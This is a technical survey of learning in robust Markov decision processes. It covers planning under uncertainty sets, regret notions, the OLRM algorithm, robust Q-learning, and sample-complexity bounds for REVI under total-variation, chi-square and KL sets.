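# Learning in robust Markov decision processes: algorithms, sample complexity and regret guarantees

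## Robust Markov decision processes and how a learner in one is judged

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions in a partly random environment. At each step the decision maker observes a state s, chooses an action a and collects a reward r(s,a). The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The model dates from the late 1940s and 1950s, when operations researchers used it for problems such as managing an inventory over time (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*).

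A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest policies depend only on the current state, while history-dependent policies can use everything that has happened so far. Either kind may randomise. The value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average. Some papers restart the process after every H steps and add up the rewards within each such episode. Others let the process run forever and multiply a reward received after t steps by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Both conventions appear below. S is the number of states and A is the number of actions.

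If the decision maker knows the transition probabilities, known methods can find the best policy. Usually the decision maker has to estimate them from data, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, warn that the best policy can be very sensitive to errors in the estimates. A robust MDP therefore replaces the next-state distribution for each state s and action a with a set of distributions, the uncertainty set U(s,a). A typical set contains every distribution within some distance of an estimate, called the nominal model. An imagined adversary, called nature, picks distributions from these sets to minimize the decision maker's expected total reward. The robust value V* is the highest expected total reward that any policy can guarantee, whatever nature picks.

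### Planning when the uncertainty set is known

Grand-Clément proves that, for arbitrary sets of transition models, computing the worst case of even a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. In the proof, nature routes the decision maker through a graph to delay each return to the only vertex with a reward. It can achieve the longest possible delay only if the graph has a tour that visits every vertex once, and deciding whether such a tour exists is a well-known NP-hard problem.

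The usual way out is to assume rectangularity: nature's choice at one state and action does not restrict its choice at any other. Under this assumption Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, a technical report that became the journal article Iyengar (2005), proved that the robust value satisfies a robust version of the Bellman equation, the standard recursion for MDPs:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ · min over p in U(s,a) of p·V ]

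Here p·V is the average of V over next states, weighted by their probabilities under p. When episodes have H steps, one drops γ and computes V backwards from the last step.

The equation solves the planning problem for two reasons. Rectangularity lets the minimum over nature's whole plan split into a separate minimum at each step, because nature's current choice doesn't restrict its later ones. The right-hand side is also a contraction, so applying it to two guesses for V gives results that differ by at most γ times the largest gap between the guesses. A planner can therefore start from any guess and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. The guesses converge to a single function, which Iyengar proves is the robust value. When the number of actions is finite, choosing the maximising action in each state gives a policy that attains this value without memory or randomness.

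One such update, or backup, shows how the criterion changes a decision. Suppose a risky action leads to a state worth 10 with nominal probability 0.8 and to a state worth 0 with probability 0.2. Ignoring immediate rewards and discounting, the action is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 under the nominal model. If U contains every distribution within total-variation distance 0.1 of the nominal one, nature can shift 0.1 of probability from the good outcome to the bad one. The probabilities then become 0.7 and 0.3, and the action is worth 7. A safe action worth 7.5 for certain is therefore worse than the risky one under the nominal model but better under the robust criterion. The safe action is better under the robust criterion whenever the radius of U, here 0.1, is greater than 0.05.

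The extra computation is modest. For total-variation sets, the inner minimum can be found by sorting the next states by value and moving probability from the best to the worst. Iyengar timed robust and ordinary value iteration on random problems with 500 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.9, using a related family of sets. Both needed a little over 150 iterations, and the robust version took just under twice as long. On random stopping problems, where the only decision is when to quit, the most cautious robust policies earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy under the nominal model, but their guaranteed reward was more than two and a half times as large. Iyengar calls these experiments preliminary.

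Rectangularity is restrictive, though. Iyengar illustrates this with an urn of 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, tells the decision maker whether it is green, and only later reveals its colour. Both steps depend on the same unknown proportion, but a rectangular model lets nature choose a different one for each step. A somewhat weaker condition, s-rectangularity, allows nature's choices for different actions in the same state to depend on each other. According to *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with $s$-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026), these two conditions are essentially the only ones under which dynamic programming works without further restrictions on the rewards.

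The rectangular model lets nature choose new transition probabilities at every visit to a state, but in many applications the true probabilities are fixed and merely unknown. Iyengar shows that the worst case is the same either way for a fixed memoryless policy. For a policy with memory, the difference can be large. In an example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions leads to a state with reward 1, the other leads to a state with reward 0, and play then returns to the start. Nature fixes which action is which before play begins. The best memoryless policy picks an action at random with equal probability at every visit and, with γ = 0.9, has an expected return of about 2.4. A policy with memory picks at random only on the first visit, learns from the result which action is rewarded, and chooses that action from then on, for an expected return of about 4.3. Memory would not help if nature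 could choose again at each visit.

### Two learning problems

So far the planner has known U. A learner does not, and the literature studies two quite different kinds of ignorance.

In the simulator problem, the learner draws samples from the nominal model and must output a robust policy. The most convenient source is a generative model, which returns a sampled next state for any state and action the learner chooses. Nature does not influence the samples, so the learner must calculate the worst case itself. It knows the shape and radius of the uncertainty sets but not their centres. The learner is not penalised for bad actions during sampling.

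In the online problem, the learner acts in the adversarial environment itself and is scored on the reward it collects along the way. It sees states and rewards but not nature's choices. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) study this setting in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, as a two-player game in which the opponent's actions are hidden. (A Markov game is an MDP in which the next state depends on the actions of more than one player.) They point out that the learner cannot reconstruct the game's rules even from infinitely many episodes, because it never knows which of the opponent's actions produced which transition. Exploring first and then committing to the best policy therefore fails.

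A policy that solves the simulator problem also performs well online. If its guaranteed return is within ε of the robust value V*, and nature stays inside the assumed sets, then its expected return falls short of V* by at most ε per episode. But a learner that performs well online has not necessarily solved the simulator problem, because nature may choose mild transitions throughout learning. The learner can then collect far more than V* without finding out what the worst case looks like.

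### Three yardsticks

In the simulator problem, a learner is judged by its sample complexity, the number of samples sufficient to find, with high probability, a policy whose worst-case value is at least V* − ε.

Online, the yardstick is some form of regret, a running total of shortfalls over K episodes. Write μ_k for the learner's policy in episode k, ν_k for nature's, and V(μ,ν) for the expected reward in an episode when the two meet. Regret against the robust value is

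Σ_k [ V* − V(μ_k, ν_k) ]

and hindsight regret is

max over μ of Σ_k [ V(μ, ν_k) − V(μ_k, ν_k) ].

The benchmark in the second formula is the single policy that would have done best against nature's actual choices. In both cases the aim is sublinear regret, meaning that total regret grows more slowly than K, so the average regret per episode goes to zero.

Hindsight regret is always at least as large as regret against the robust value, because the maximum includes the robust policy, which earns at least V* in every episode whatever nature does. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, show that the gap can be large with the example of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays rock for the first half of the games and paper for the second. Playing the three moves at random guarantees an average of zero, which is the robust value, so a learner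 who does this has no regret against it. Always playing paper would have won half the games and drawn the rest, so the same learner has a hindsight regret of K/2. A learner can therefore match the robust value by avoiding being exploited, even if it never exploits a weak opponent.

### Why hindsight regret is usually given up

Hindsight regret is the standard measure in much of online learning, and it would be the natural choice here if anyone could keep it small. Tian and colleagues prove that in general nobody can. For any horizon H and number of episodes K there is a game, with at most two states per step, two actions for the learner and four for the opponent, in which every algorithm suffers hindsight regret of order at least

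min{ √(2^H K), K }.

Their proof uses a "combination lock". A start state is followed by H layers, each with two states labelled 0 and 1. In every episode, the opponent tosses a fair coin for each layer to decide which state is good and which is bad. The learner sees the labels but not which states are good. The combination is a string X of H bits that stays the same in all episodes. From a good state, the action that matches the combination leads to the next layer's good state, and the other action leads to its bad state. The matching action is the layer's bit of X if the current label is 0, and the opposite bit if it is 1. From a bad state, both actions lead to the next layer's bad state. The learner can earn a reward only in the last layer, where it receives 1 with probability 1/2 + ε in the good state and 1/2 − ε in the bad one.

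A policy that uses X does well in every episode, whichever labels are good, so the hindsight benchmark is high. But the learner has almost no way to find X. Because the good labels are drawn afresh each episode, the next label is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the learner does, and the transitions it observes reveal nothing about X. Its only information about X is the payoff at the end of the episode, which improves only if it got every bit right.

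The learner in effect faces 2^H slot machines, one of which pays slightly more than the others, and can try one per episode. Finding the better machine takes on the order of 2^H/ε² tries. Tian and colleagues set ε to √(2^H/K), capped at 1/4, which is just small enough that K episodes are too few to find it. The learner therefore loses about ε in each of the K episodes, which gives the bound. A game with H = 30 has short episodes and only about sixty states, but 2^H is about 1.07 billion, so a learner needs on the order of a billion episodes before its regret can stop growing in proportion to K.

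In the same game, the learner has no positive regret against the robust value. The opponent has moves that force the learner into the bad final state, so V* is only 1/2 − ε, and every policy earns at least that much.

Liu and colleagues show that worst-case hindsight regret is of order min{K, 2^H} even when the learner sees the opponent's actions and the opponent keeps to one fixed strategy, provided the strategy may depend on the history of the episode. This holds in a game whose number of states and actions does not grow with H. An opponent with a memory can imitate a decision problem with hidden states, and such problems are known to require exponentially many episodes. Regret of order √K against the best memoryless policy becomes possible if the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode, but the computation is still intractable in general.

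There are exceptions, all of which restrict nature. If nature plays the same memoryless policy in every episode, the learner faces an ordinary MDP and can achieve hindsight regret of Õ(√(H³SAK)). Sublinear hindsight regret is also possible if only the rewards are adversarial and the transitions stay fixed. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) also reviews work in which an adversary may corrupt the transitions only up to a total budget C, where the regret grows as √K + C. Without such limits, and when the benchmark may be a history-dependent policy, the same paper reports that the best achievable rate is √((SA)^H K) up to logarithmic factors, which is exponential in the episode length.

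Most work on fully adversarial transitions therefore measures regret against a weaker benchmark, the robust value, as Lim, Xu and Mannor did in 2013. Tian and colleagues achieve regret of order K^(2/3) against it without seeing the opponent's moves, and *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) improves this rate to √K. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) defines an intermediate measure that is always at least as demanding as regret against the robust value and equals hindsight regret when the opponent never changes its policy.

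## Learning which parts of the environment are adversarial: Lim, Xu and Mannor (2013)

Lim, Xu and Mannor (2013), in *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, made what they describe as the first attempt at learning in robust MDPs. Their learner works online. It is given the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, and an uncertainty set U(s,a) for every state-action pair. Nature may choose freely from U(s,a) only at a subset F of the pairs, which the learner doesn't know, and its choices there may depend on the history and on the learner's strategy. Every other pair is benign, with a next-state distribution that is fixed but unknown. The learner can't see nature's choices, which rules out older algorithms for games, such as R-Max.

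No learner can keep hindsight regret small against such an opponent, so Lim and colleagues measure regret against a robust value V*, which a planner could guarantee if it knew F and the true distribution at every benign pair. V* is at least as high as the robust value computed from the given uncertainty sets, and often higher, because the distributions at benign pairs are fixed. To match V*, the learner has to find out where it needs to guard against the adversary.

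### Why neither extreme works

A learner could treat every state-action pair as adversarial and play the standard robust policy, but this can lose reward when some pairs are benign. In the earlier choice between a safe action worth 7.5 and a risky one worth 8 under the nominal model, the robust policy takes the safe action, which loses 0.5 each time if the risky pair is benign and the nominal model is right.

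The opposite approach is to treat every state-action pair as random and run a standard algorithm for ordinary MDPs, such as UCRL2. UCRL2 estimates the transition probabilities from its own visits, gives each action the highest value that is still plausible given the data, and follows the resulting policy. Lim and colleagues construct an example in which this fails. Action a1 leads to a region with an average reward of g* = 0.18 per step. Action a2 leads to a state s1, from which nature can send the learner either to a region with reward g* + β = 0.25 or to another state, s4. Action a3 leads directly to s4, where nature can choose between a region with reward 0.25 and one with reward g* − α = 0.01 (so β = 0.07 and α = 0.17). The robust choice is a1, because nature can hold the average reward of a2 and a3 to 0.01.

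Nature's behavior is benign at first, and the learner spends T steps on a2 and T steps on a3, earning 0.25 per step on both. Nature then switches, sending s1 to s4 and s4 to the bad region. If the learner stays with a2 for another T steps, it earns 0.01 per step. Its total is 0.51T, while a1 would have earned 0.54T over the same 3T steps, so the regret is 0.03T. Nature can make T arbitrarily large, so regret grows linearly with time.

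UCRL2 keeps choosing a2 because its estimates are wrong in a way that more data of this kind won't correct. Half of the recorded visits to s1 led to s4, and half of the recorded visits to s4 led to the bad region. UCRL2 multiplies the two and estimates that a2 ends badly with probability one quarter, which gives it a value of 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.19, still above 0.18. But a2 actually ended badly half the time and earned 0.13 on average, because all the good visits to s4 came through a3 and all the bad ones through a2. Nature has violated the Markov property, which UCRL2 relies on and which requires that what happens at s4 not depend on how the learner got there.

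### The OLRM algorithm

Lim and colleagues' algorithm, OLRM, starts as UCRL2 and adds a test for adversarial behavior. The strategy comes from work on bandits, where a learner repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payoffs. In *The best of both worlds*, Bubeck and Slivkins (2012) start by assuming that payoffs are random, keep checking conditions that random payoffs would almost certainly satisfy, and switch to an algorithm for adversarial payoffs if a condition fails. OLRM makes this switch separately for each state-action pair that fails its test.

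The algorithm keeps a list F̂ of suspected pairs, which is empty at first. It computes values backwards from the last step of the episode, with steps numbered from 0 to H − 1. For a pair on the list it uses the robust backup:

Q_h(s,a) = min{ H − h, r(s,a) + min over p in U(s,a) of p·V_{h+1} }

For any other pair it uses the observed frequencies p̂ of the next states, plus a bonus that shrinks with the number of visits N:

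Q_h(s,a) = min{ H − h, r(s,a) + p̂·V_{h+1} + H √( (2/N) log(2SAHm²/δ) ) }

Here m is the number of policies computed so far, δ is the tolerated failure probability, and the cap H − h is the largest total reward possible in the remaining steps. The learner takes the action with the highest Q in each state and keeps this policy until either the visit count of some pair doubles or the pair just visited fails the stochasticity check and joins F̂. It then computes a new policy, even in the middle of an episode. Recomputation is rare because each pair can join F̂ only once and can double its count only about log₂ τ times in τ steps.

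The check compares what the learner expected from a pair with what it got. On the j-th visit, let p̂_j be the estimate in use, V_j the value function for the following step, and s'_j the state that actually came next. After n visits to the pair and τ steps in all, the pair fails if

Σ_j [ p̂_j·V_j − V_j(s'_j) ] > 5H √( nS log(4SAHτ²/δ) ).

The left side is the accumulated shortfall. At a benign state-action pair, chance and estimation error would make it exceed the right side only with small probability.

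The check is one-sided and detects only shortfalls. If nature alternates between two next states of equal value, the transitions do not look random, but there is no shortfall and the pair passes. Lim and colleagues summarise the principle as "if it is not broke, don't fix it". The learner never needs to establish whether a pair is in F, which may be impossible because an adversary can imitate a random process indefinitely. It only needs to detect when the pair reduces its reward. In the example above, the shortfall appears at s4. After T good visits, nature can send the learner from s4 to the bad region only about √T times, up to constants and logarithms, before the pair fails the check.

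In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, one reviewer worried that the threshold, which grows with n, would eventually exceed the largest possible difference between two values, so that an adversary who behaved well for long enough could never be detected. Lim, Xu and Mannor replied that the left side is a running total, which can grow in proportion to n, while the threshold grows only as √n. The reviewer accepted this.

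Detection can still be slow. Suppose H = 10, S = 5, A = 2 and δ = 0.05, and the learner visits the pair once every ten steps. The check can't fire at all before about 4,700 visits. After 10,000 visits, it fires only if the average shortfall per visit exceeds about 6.3, although the next state is worth at most 9. The total undetected shortfall can then reach about 63,000, over a period in which no policy could have earned more than 100,000. After a million visits, the required average has fallen to 0.72.

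### The regret bound

The proof uses three lemmas. The first shows that after N visits to a benign pair, the estimated average p̂·V exceeds the true average p·V by at most H√(S/N), up to constants and logarithms. The factor √S appears because V depends on the data, so the bound has to cover errors in the whole estimated distribution.

By the second lemma, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, no benign pair ever joins the list. A shortfall at a benign pair comes partly from estimation error, which the first lemma bounds, and partly from unlucky draws of the next state, which the Azuma–Hoeffding concentration inequality bounds. Errors of order √(S/N) add up to order √(nS) over n visits, which explains the form of the threshold.

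According to the third lemma, the computed values are always optimistic, meaning at least as high as V*. The difficult case is an adversarial pair that has not yet failed the check, because the learner estimates p̂ from data that nature produced. But every distribution that nature can pick gives the next state an average value at least as high as the worst distribution in U(s,a) does. The average value under p̂ can therefore fall below the worst case only through sampling error, which the bonus covers.

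Given optimism, the regret is at most the gap between the computed values and the rewards that the learner collects. At benign pairs the gap closes as the estimates improve. Pairs on the list already have their worst-case value. An adversarial pair that is still off the list has passed every check so far, so its total shortfall is at most of order H√(nS). Adding such terms over all SA pairs, whose visits sum to HK, gives at most H√S · √(SA·HK), and this is the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every number of episodes K, the regret is at most

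Õ( S H^{3/2} √(AK) ).

UCRL2 has the same dependence on S, A and the number of steps when every pair is benign, so the unknown adversary does not worsen the dependence on these quantities. The bound is √S times larger than the Õ(√(H³SAK)) achievable when nature never changes its policy. With H = 10, S = 5 and A = 2, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on average regret falls to 1 per episode after 50,000 episodes.

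### Average reward and the experiment

A second version, OLRM2, drops the episodes and maximises the long-run average reward. It requires that, whatever nature picks, the MDP is communicating (some policy leads from any state to any other) and unichain (under any fixed policy the process settles into a single set of recurring states). A policy's average reward then doesn't depend on the starting state. Without this condition, even the best robust policy's average may depend on it, and Lim and colleagues leave that case to future research.

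Since there is no episode length, the check uses the span of the bias function instead of H. A state's bias is how much starting there adds to or subtracts from total reward compared with the long-run average, and the span is the difference between the highest and lowest bias. The regret after τ steps is Õ(S B √(Aτ)), where B is the largest span for any optimal robust policy.

Lim and colleagues ran OLRM2 on the three-action example, with the numbers given above, for about eight million steps. OLRM2 ended with more total reward than the optimal robust policy, and UCRL2 ended with less. A standard robust policy that treated every pair as adversarial did badly. OLRM2 can beat V* because it collects 0.25 per step while nature is benign and switches to a safer policy when nature becomes adversarial. The experiment is weak evidence of how the algorithm would do elsewhere, because it covers a single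 problem built to make UCRL2 fail. Two of the NeurIPS reviewers complained about this, and Lim and colleagues replied that the paper was mostly theoretical and the simulation a proof of concept.

### Where the uncertainty sets come from

The main limit of the 2013 result is that the learner must know U(s,a) at the adversarial pairs. The guarantee no longer holds if this set is too small. If it is too large, the learner guards against moves that nature can't make, and the lost reward doesn't show up in the regret bound, because V* is computed from the same set and is also lower. One reviewer called the setting contrived for this reason. The reviewer also thought the split between benign and adversarial pairs was artificial, since a benign pair is just a pair whose set contains one distribution. (Infra-Bayesian theory later takes a similarly unified view.) The authors agreed that learning the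 sets was one of their ultimate goals, but defended the split by pointing to their example, in which adversarial pairs destroy the Markov property.

The 2013 paper ends by noting that preliminary results give very similar bounds when the learner knows only a class of nested uncertainty sets. The journal version, *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Lim, Xu and Mannor, 2016), presents finding the right description of the uncertainty from data as the central problem. Xu (2018) describes the extended algorithm in *Practicable Robust Markov Decision Processes*. It also checks the pairs on the list, comparing their outcomes with the worst case in the set currently assumed. When a pair does significantly worse than that, the learner moves to the smallest set in the class that is consistent with the outcomes.

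If each class contains at most C sets, the regret is Õ(H^{3/2}(√S + √C)√(SAK)), so a learner can choose among as many as S candidate sets per state-action pair without changing the order of the bound. For an infinite family, such as all sets of one shape with an unknown radius, regret grows as the two-thirds power of the number of steps instead of the square root, and the learner still has to guess the right shape.

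### Later work with a stronger benchmark

More recent papers restrict nature in other ways, which lets them bound hindsight regret, as OLRM does not. In *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) restrict how much the transitions change, but not where. They measure the change by C^P, the sum over all steps of all episodes of the largest distance, at any state-action pair, between the actual next-state distribution and a fixed reference model. Their algorithm achieves the √K + C^P rate already mentioned for hindsight regret, ignoring logarithms and factors of H, S and A, even if an adversary also picks the rewards and the learner doesn't know C^P in advance. They compare the learner with the best fixed policy under the transitions that actually occurred, whereas earlier work on corrupted MDPs used the best policy for the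 uncorrupted model.

This bound is useful when corruption is rare or slight. If nature instead alternates between two deterministic outcomes at a single state-action pair from one episode to the next, no reference model is close to both, so C^P is at least K and the bound allows linear regret. OLRM can handle such a pair, but its regret guarantee is only relative to the robust value.

*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* studies this case under hindsight regret. Nature controls the transitions at Λ fixed steps of every episode, and the learner knows which steps these are but needs no uncertainty sets. The learner optimises over the probabilities of reaching each state and action given particular outcomes of the adversarial steps. These probabilities depend only on the benign steps, so they are the same in every episode. Against the best history-dependent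 policy, the leading term of the regret is Õ(H S^Λ √(SA^{Λ+1}K)), which is exponential in Λ but not in H. With S = 5 and A = 2, each further adversarial step multiplies this term by about 7. If the adversarial steps are consecutive and the benchmark is the best memoryless policy, the factor per step falls to √A, or about 1.4, but the algorithm is no longer computationally efficient.

The exponential rate given earlier for the case where nature controls every transition comes from *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026). The paper also shows that the best policy in this case must use the history of the episode.

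A learner who doesn't know which Λ steps are adversarial can run one copy of the algorithm for each possible set of adversarial steps (45 copies when H = 10 and Λ = 2) and use a bandit algorithm to choose among them. Each episode gives feedback only to the copy that played it, so the learner must try copies at random in some episodes, and the regret grows as K^{2/3}. According to the paper, this rate is due to the generic reduction, and an algorithm that reasons directly about which steps are adversarial should be able to improve on it.

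## Learning a robust policy from a simulator: robust Q-learning and sample-complexity bounds

OLRM interacts with the adversary while it learns, whereas a learner in the simulator problem sees only the nominal model. The results below all assume that the real environment lies inside the uncertainty sets around that model. The simulator must therefore be accurate to within a known radius, and infra-Bayesian writers object to this requirement.

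### Robust Q-learning

Q-learning is a standard algorithm that learns to act without estimating transition probabilities. It keeps a table of values Q(s,a), and after each transition from s to s' it moves Q(s,a) a fraction α of the way towards r(s,a) + γ · max over a' of Q(s',a'). Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, add a worst-case term. They work with costs; in terms of rewards, their update is

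Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [ r(s,a) + γ · max over a' of Q(s',a') + γ · min over x in X̂(s,a) of x·V ]

where V(s) is the highest Q-value in state s. Each x is a deviation from the nominal distribution p, a list of changes to the next-state probabilities that add up to zero. The average value under p + x is p·V + x·V. The sampled state s' provides an estimate of the first part, and the learner can compute the second without knowing p.

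However, the set of possible deviations depends on p, because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. Roy and colleagues drop this constraint and minimise over a larger proxy region X̂, which may include "distributions" with negative entries. For example, if the next state is certain and is also the worst one, no valid deviation can lower the value, but the proxy term still does.

The number β measures how much larger the proxy region is. It is the greatest distance, over all state-action pairs, from a point in the proxy region to the nearest possible deviation, where distance is the sum of absolute differences. If γ(1 + β) < 1 and the step sizes α shrink at a suitable rate, Roy and colleagues prove that the Q-values converge with probability 1. The largest error in the limit is at most

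γβ / (1 − γ(1 + β))

times the largest robust Q-value. If β = 0, the limit is exact.

This guarantee weakens quickly as β grows. With γ = 0.9, β = 0.05 allows an error of 82%, and at β = 0.12 there is no guarantee. For total-variation sets of radius ρ, β equals 2ρ whenever some next state has nominal probability zero. This is the case in most simulators, where only a few states are reachable in one step. A radius of 0.025 then allows the 82% error, and a radius of 0.06 leaves no guarantee.

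The proxy region also has to differ between state-action pairs. One of the examples in the paper is a ball of the same radius everywhere, for which the worst-case term amounts to adding a fixed quantity to every update. But a deduction that is the same for every state and action lowers all values equally and leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged, so the algorithm ends up with the same policy as ordinary Q-learning. (Tasks with terminal states are an exception, because there the deduction acts as a charge for every further step.)

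Roy and colleagues extend the method to problems too large for a table by approximating V as a weighted sum of features. Their proof for this case requires that nature's choice make every next state less than 1/γ times as likely as it was during training. With γ = 0.9, nature can then raise a probability by at most 11%, and it can never send the learner to a state the simulator does not reach.

They tested the table-based algorithms on tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard set of test problems, including FrozenLake (crossing a slippery grid), CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Taxi. They perturbed the training model by moving the learner to a random state after each action with a small probability, between 0.001 and 0.3 depending on the task, and then evaluated the learned policies in the unperturbed environment. They chose the size of the region by ten-fold cross-validation. They report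 that the robust versions did better than the ordinary ones, but they show the results only as graphs. The comparison also favours the robust versions, because it compares the best of several robust models with a single ordinary one. Average scores varied erratically with the size of the region, which they attribute to small samples.

The convergence theorem is asymptotic. It gives no bound on the error after any finite number of samples.

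### The REVI algorithm

Panaganti and Kalathil (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, supply such a bound for an algorithm that does estimate the transition probabilities. Their robust empirical value iteration (REVI) works as follows:

1. Ask the generative model for N next states at every state-action pair, NSA samples in all.
2. Estimate each nominal distribution by the observed frequencies p̂.
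3. Build an uncertainty set of the known shape and radius around each p̂.
4. Starting from Q = 0, apply the robust Bellman update with these sets a fixed number of times.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest Q-value.

Because REVI stores p̂, it can keep its sets within the limits of probability and needs no proxy region.

The proof splits the shortfall of the resulting policy π into three parts. Write V^π for the worst-case value of π, and put a hat on any value computed from the estimated sets. Then

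|V* − V^π| ≤ |V* − V̂*| + |V̂* − V̂^π| + |V̂^π − V^π|.

The middle term is the error from stopping the iteration after k updates, which is at most 2γ^(k+1)/(1 − γ)². The other two terms are the sampling errors in the optimal value and in the value of π. Each sampling error is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the largest error in a single worst-case backup, so the remaining step in the proof is to bound that error.

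This is easy in an ordinary MDP, because p̂·V is correct on average for any fixed V, but the estimated worst case in a robust MDP is biased. The earlier risky action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.8 and to a state worth 0 otherwise, so with a total-variation radius of 0.1 its true worst-case value is 7. A learner with a single sample sees the good state 80% of the time and estimates a worst case of 9. Otherwise it sees the bad state and estimates 0, because no outcome is worse. The average estimate is 7.2, which is too optimistic.

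For total-variation sets, Panaganti and Kalathil handle the bias by showing that the backup error is at most twice the largest value of |p̂·μ − p·μ| over all vectors μ with entries no larger than 1/(1 − γ). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a sample average, bounds this difference for any one μ. To extend the bound to all μ, they use a covering argument, in which they choose a finite grid of vectors such that every μ is close to one of them and apply the inequality at each grid point. The bound depends on the logarithm of the grid's size, which is exponential in S, so the covering argument multiplies the error bound by √S and the number of samples required by S.

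The table gives the total number of samples for each type of set, omitting logarithmic and constant factors. Here p' is nature's distribution, ρ is the radius, and c is a constant above 2 that depends on the problem.

| Uncertainty set | Distance between p' and p | Sufficient number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary MDP) | – | SA / ((1−γ)³ε²) |
| Total variation | ½ Σ \|p' − p\| | S²A / ((1−γ)⁴ε²) |
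| Chi-square | Σ (p' − p)² / p | (1+ρ) S²A / ((1−γ)⁴ε²) |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | Σ p' log(p'/p) | S²A e^{c/(1−γ)} / (ρ²(1−γ)⁴ε²) |

With all its constants, the total-variation bound requires

N ≥ 72γ²S / ((1−γ)⁴ε²) · log( 144γSA / (δε(1−γ)²) )

samples per pair for a success probability of 1 − 2δ. For a small problem with S = 10, A = 2, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 9 × 10⁷ samples per pair, or 1.8 billion altogether, to come within 1 of the optimum (values can be at most 10) with probability 0.9. The computation, by contrast, takes only 63 rounds of updates. For KL sets, the exponential factor alone is more than 480 million at γ = 0.9.

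### Does robustness pay?

Panaganti and Kalathil also prove that the best policy for the nominal model can have a worst-case value lower than the robust optimum by an amount proportional to 1/(1 − γ). The gap cannot grow faster than this, because values are at most 1/(1 − γ).

Their example is less dramatic than the theorem sounds, because the robust policy gives up a large gain to avoid a small loss. From state 0, the learner can stay put and earn nothing, or move right to state 1 for a penalty slightly greater than γ. Under the nominal model, it then earns 1 at every step. Under the only alternative model, it earns 1 once and returns to state 0, where moving right incurs the penalty again. With γ = 0.9, the nominal policy of always moving right is worth 8.09 under the nominal model and −0.048 under the alternative, while the robust policy stays put and earns 0 under both. The loss under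 the alternative grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), but with a constant of about 1/200.

Panaganti and Kalathil tested REVI on the gambler's problem, in which a player bets on coin flips until reaching $100 or going broke. The nominal probability of heads was 0.6. The total variation uncertainty set had radius 0.4, which allows that probability to fall to 0.2, and the chi-square set had radius 0.2, which allows it to fall to about 0.38. They played 1,000 games at each of several true probabilities. As heads became less likely, the ordinary policy's success rate fell sharply and the robust policy did consistently better. They trained REVI with 100, 500 and 3,000 samples per state-action pair, and with enough samples it closely followed the exact robust policy, so the theoretical sample sizes are far larger than this problem needs.

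On an 8 × 8 FrozenLake grid, the learner moved in the intended direction with probability 0.4 in training and 0.2 in testing, and random actions replaced some of its choices in testing. The robust policy again did consistently better. A search over total-variation radii from 0.1 to 1.6 found that 1.2 worked best at every level of noise. This is odd because total-variation distance never exceeds 1, so all radii from 1 upwards describe the same set. The code may measure distance on a different scale.

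### Which factors are unavoidable

Panaganti and Kalathil left open whether the extra factors of S and 1/(1 − γ) were real or came from their proof. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, settle this for total-variation sets. They analyse essentially the same algorithm and show that

Õ( SA / ((1−γ)² max{1−γ, ρ} ε²) )

samples are enough, with a lower bound that matches up to logarithms for almost all radii. Both extra factors disappear. A robust policy is never harder to learn than an ordinary one, and it is easier when ρ exceeds 1 − γ. In the small problem above with ρ = 0.5, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the 2022 bound gives 2 million samples, the ordinary rate 20,000 and the new bound 4,000.

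Large radii require fewer samples because nature can move probability ρ to the worst state from any state. The robust values of different states therefore differ by at most 1/(γ max{1−γ, ρ}), which is 2.2 in the example, whereas ordinary values can differ by up to 10. This smaller range reduces the noise in the estimates. To remove the factor S, Shi and colleagues replace the covering argument with a leave-one-out argument, which compares the estimated value function with one that does not depend on the samples from the state-action pair being analysed.

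For chi-square sets, Shi and colleagues again remove a factor of S, which leaves a sample bound of Õ(SA(1+ρ)/((1−γ)⁴ε²)). However, they prove that the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ) is unavoidable when ρ is about 1, so robust learning then needs more samples than ordinary learning by a factor of 1/(1 − γ).

Rare transitions are a likely reason. Suppose a next state has a nominal probability of one in a million and the radius is 0.1. Nature can raise this probability to about 10% under total variation, 1.2% under KL and 0.03% under chi-square. The total-variation increase is the same whatever the nominal probability, so the learner needn't estimate it. Under KL and chi-square, the increase depends on the nominal probability, which is hard to estimate when it is small.

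For KL sets, later papers replaced the exponential factor with a dependence on p_min, the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, prove that for ρ ≤ 1 the ordinary rate SA/((1−γ)³ε²) grows, up to logarithms, by a factor of at most

min{ e^{2ρ/p_min}, 1 + 2√ρ/p_min, 2/p_min } + √ρ/(1−γ).

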